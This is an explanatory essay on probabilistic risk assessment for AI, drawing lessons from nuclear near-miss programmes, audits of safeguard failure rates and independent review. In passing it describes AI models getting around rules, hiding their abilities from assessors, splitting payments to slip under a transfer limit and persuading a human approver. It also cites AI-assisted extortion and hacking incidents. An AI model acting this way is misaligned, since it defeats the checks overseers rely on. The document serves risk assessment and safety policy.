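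The workshop report separates two questions, though it does not explicitly say which proposal suits which task. The first is whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, which calls for a risk model that is clearest near that threshold. The network is meant to provide this. The second is which safeguard would help most. Analysts need accurate pathways to answer that, and the scenario method provides them step by step. A regulator enforcing a limit needs a cautious upper estimate, while a company choosing between two safeguards may only need to know which one helps more. Scenario totals are a poor basis for enforcing a limit because they leave out every scenario that nobody modelled, and a network with a missing variable has the same weakness.

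### A register of assumptions

Both kinds of model depend on assumptions that may stop being true. The log in the PRA for AI framework already records assumptions and the reasons for them. Workshop participants also wanted assessors to track the evidence for each assumption, so that they would notice when new information undermined it.

The proposed $1 billion limit on harm from AI-assisted cyber attack provides a good example, because vetted release meets it only if vetting keeps out most professional criminals (tier 3). A register entry might look like this, with an invented range, owner and reopening event:

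| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Vetting removes all but 0.9% of the harm that professional criminals would do with public access |
| Evidence | The analysts' judgement; no measurements |
| Prior | 0.9%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 10% |
| Owner | Head of customer verification |
| Effect on the result | Added harm is $0.32 billion a year at 0.9% and passes $1 billion at about 4.7% |
| Reopen if | More than 2 of 100 test impostors pass, or a vetted account takes part in a confirmed attack |

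The plausible range extends well past 4.7%, so the claim that vetted release meets the limit is still uncertain. Someone who saw only the $0.32 billion figure would not know this.

The entry should also record how firmly the assessors hold the prior. In the threshold proposal, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose the 0.9% prior counts as much as 100 test applications, and an audit then submits 100 real applications from test impostors, of which 4 pass. The updated estimate is (0.9 + 4) / 200, or about 2.5%. If the prior counts as much as 1,000 applications, the same audit raises the estimate only to about 1.2%. Assessors must record the weight before the audit, because a large enough weight could make almost any bad result look harmless.

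Workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule is not enough. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption. But a company's head of customer verification may not want to reopen an entry about how well that verification works, so someone outside the company also needs access to the evidence, which few outsiders currently have.

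A full register of assumptions could run to hundreds of entries. Assessors can vary each assumption, rank the entries by how much the result changes, and check the most influential ones first. They should also vary some assumptions together, because two safeguards that back each other up may each look unimportant unless assessors consider both failing at once.

### Checking a forecast of 1 in 1,000

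Suppose an assessor forecasts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and ten years pass without one. That outcome had a 99% chance under this forecast and would have had a 90% chance under a forecast of 1 in 100, so it barely helps distinguish between them. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

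Assessors can check intermediate steps much sooner. In the ransomware model, attackers without AI have a 50% chance of running malicious code once they are inside a network. If experts predict that an AI model raises this to 70%, researchers can give the same task to people with and without its help. They would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. Murray and colleagues note that these studies are expensive and soon go out of date, because each one covers a particular AI model. Even if the studies support the estimate for every step, the total can be wrong, either because the steps depend on one another or because attackers have another route.

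Analysts can also test a risk model on past periods by giving it only the information available before a certain date, then comparing its forecast with what happened next. The threshold proposal suggests trying this on two campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a state-sponsored espionage campaign, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The test must also include periods and targets without attacks, because a model that predicted attacks everywhere would pass a test made up only of attacks that happened.

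Such tests also have practical problems. Sources differ widely in how much damage they report, and a language model used as an estimator may have learned the outcomes in training. As criminals adopt AI, records of attacks without it will become scarce. The workshop report warns that experiments with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure how much AI adds.

Independent teams can usefully agree on which safeguard would prevent more harm even when their estimates of total damage differ. If one team expects $50 billion of damage a year and another expects $5 billion, but both find that better filters would prevent more of it than stricter vetting, a company can choose filters with some confidence. The workshop report recommends combining several risk models, as weather forecasters do. However, forecasters can weight each weather model by its past accuracy, and nobody has a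 comparable record for AI catastrophes. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the teams used the same benchmarks, attack catalogue and experts.

### How nuclear regulators use near-misses

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, learns about rare accidents by studying events that could have led to one. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after Lewis's group and the Three Mile Island inquiry urged it to draw more on operating experience. Plant operators report events to the NRC, and reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Analysts assess the rest, if necessary by entering the failures in a risk model of that plant and calculating how close the reactor came to core damage.

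The Reactor Safety Study's loss-of-power sequence at Surry shows how this works. Once outside power has failed, only two steps remain, a failure of the backup cooling and a long outage, so the probability of a core melt is:

0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page defines a precursor as an event with at least a 1 in 1 million probability of leading to core damage, although the threshold is higher for some reactor shutdowns. An event is "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000. When equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

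In 2024 the programme reviewed 165 reports, analysed 24 and found nine precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), and an inspection revealed a tenth. Six of the ten involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their ventilation, which suggests where operators should look for a shared weakness. A regulator who only counted near-misses would not see that two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

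The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the results of its near-miss analyses to correct its plant models, for example in how they treat common-cause failures and recovery by operators. Near-misses test the models only partially, because they show how often accident sequences begin and how often early safeguards fail, but analysts still take the probabilities of later failures from the models.

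Assessors could treat Anthropic's four hacking incidents in the same way. The isolation had failed and AI models had entered real systems, so assessors would need to estimate the chance that nobody would notice in time and the chance that severe damage would then follow. If those chances were 20% and 5%, which are invented figures, each incident would be a near-miss with a 1 in 100 chance of severe damage. The NRC can base such figures on tests of pumps and valves, but AI assessors would mostly be guessing. They also have few cases to work with, because developers and others have not documented near-misses well.

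### Reports, usage records and failure rates

A precursor programme depends on people reporting events, including those that did no harm. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain events that became public. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 incidents from one such database, covering less than six months of 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 and unreliable outputs for 36. Few involved bias or a gradual decline in performance, probably because companies rarely disclose internal failures.

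Turning these counts into rates requires data on how often people used the systems. Many reports also omit which tools the AI used or how much it contributed. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents, which should help, but the NRC had to collect 165 mostly minor reports to find nine precursors.

Developers' usage records could supply the missing totals. They could also show how criminals use AI models, although a developer has no such records for a model that people run on their own computers. A count of detected misuse leaves out the misuse that filters miss, but developers can estimate that amount by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 harmful conversations, and reviewers find 3 more in a random sample of 10,000 that it did not flag. If there were 100 million unflagged conversations, the filter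 probably missed about 30,000 harmful ones.

Safeguard failure rates are probably the easiest of these data to improve. In the vetting example, if skilled impostors submitted 63 test applications and all were rejected, the result would rule out a pass rate above 4.7% with 95% confidence. An auditor could run this test in weeks. The test would have to account for repeated attempts, since a criminal with a 1% chance of passing each time has almost a 10% chance of getting at least one of ten applications through.

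The rate must also include requests that arrive while the safeguard is not running. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests but is switched off for 5% of them, about 6% get through. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover contractors' exchanges for eleven months, which shows that gaps in coverage can matter more than the requests a running filter misses.

### Reviewers who do not gain from the answer

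Workshop participants thought an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outsiders to use their own information to challenge those models. The report also suggests research into assigning reviewers at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

The NRC separates these roles within one agency. When its commissioners moved the precursor programme to the research office in 1998, they insisted that it stay independent of the staff who license reactors. METR's reviews of AI developers provide some independence, but the companies can limit what METR publishes, and METR needs their cooperation to get access.

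A published risk model could show attackers which step is easiest or which defence is weakest. Participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings for the public and detailed scenarios and estimates for trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive. Tiered disclosure makes sense for biological weapons, but for ransomware, where the steps come from a public catalogue, secrecy would protect less and would prevent critics from finding errors like those in the published cyber models. A developer who withholds numbers should at least publish the total, its range and a ranking of the most important assumptions, and let an independent reviewer confirm them.

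Companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. Participants suggested legally protecting those who report a danger in good faith before fixing it. They pointed to aviation, where companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to regulators and NASA set up a separate reporting system.

Some participants looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many independent modelling teams, for a way to reach an overall judgement. The report warns that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments and made its conclusions too cautious. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to play down risk. Several people who wrote the report also have a stake in its advice, because they work for organisations that build risk models and could benefit from the demand it recommends creating.

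### Can AI developers offer guarantees?

Touzet and colleagues argue against relying on probabilities alone. In the five industries they studied, companies must show that a system withstands certain severe events, however unlikely, and use probabilities for the rest. A reactor must keep its core cool after a major pipe break, even if another safety system fails at the same time. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Banks must pass stress tests that simulate a severe recession.

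The US Navy's submarine safety programme certifies a submarine only on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as measurements of the hull and records of where materials came from. It excludes probabilistic risk assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. Elsewhere, analysts use probabilities to assess the risks of new submarine technology, such as fires from lithium-ion batteries.

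Touzet and colleagues want developers to prove that the worst AI outcomes cannot happen, and say their probability "must be zero". They accept that nobody can do this for current AI models, because engineers cannot list a fixed set of accidents for a general-purpose system to withstand, models can find ways around rules, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI that engineers can prove is safe, and into how existing models reach their decisions. Risk estimates may become less reliable as models learn to hide their abilities, which is when guarantees would matter most.

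The comparison with other industries is weaker than it first appears. A guarantee that an airliner can climb after losing one engine covers only that event, and the plane may still crash after losing two. The main cybersecurity example, a severity score for software flaws, provides no guarantee.

Developers can make narrower guarantees about the systems around an AI model. For instance, a bank could build its payment system to require a code for any transfer above $10,000, from a device that only a human holds. This rule holds however the model behaves, provided the bank configures it correctly. Anthropic's hacking exercises show that even a simple barrier can fail through a configuration error. If the rule is configured correctly, the model could still make many payments of $9,999 or persuade the person with the device to approve a larger one. Such limits are worth having because engineers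 can inspect them, but they do not prove that the model itself is safe.

### Do unvalidated numbers do more harm than good?

Sceptics can accept all these requirements and still object to publishing a probability before anyone has met them. People give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones, as Touzet and colleagues acknowledge. They are also more likely to repeat a figure than its error range, as happened with the summary of the 1975 reactor study. According to the workshop report, a small change in an uncertain assumption can reverse a model's conclusion, and extra detail may only make poor data look more accurate. A developer who wants to release a model could present a favourable estimate as science, and a regulator without the staff to check it might defer to it.

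The usual reply is that decisions made without numbers contain hidden ones. Suppose a company expects a release to bring $2 billion in benefits and would cancel it if the expected harm were greater. If the only serious danger is a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, then by going ahead the company acts as if the probability is below:

$2 billion / $1 trillion = 0.002, or 1 in 500

Calling the risk "very low" does not avoid this judgement. It only makes the judgement harder to challenge.

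The company does need to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 in 500, but an analyst's estimate may not be accurate enough to settle the matter. If the plausible range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, the whole range is below that threshold and even a rough estimate is useful. If it runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, the risk could be on either side of the threshold, and an analyst who reports only the middle of the range gives the company false confidence. In that case, the company could pay for the test most likely to narrow the range, or release the model to fewer people for now.
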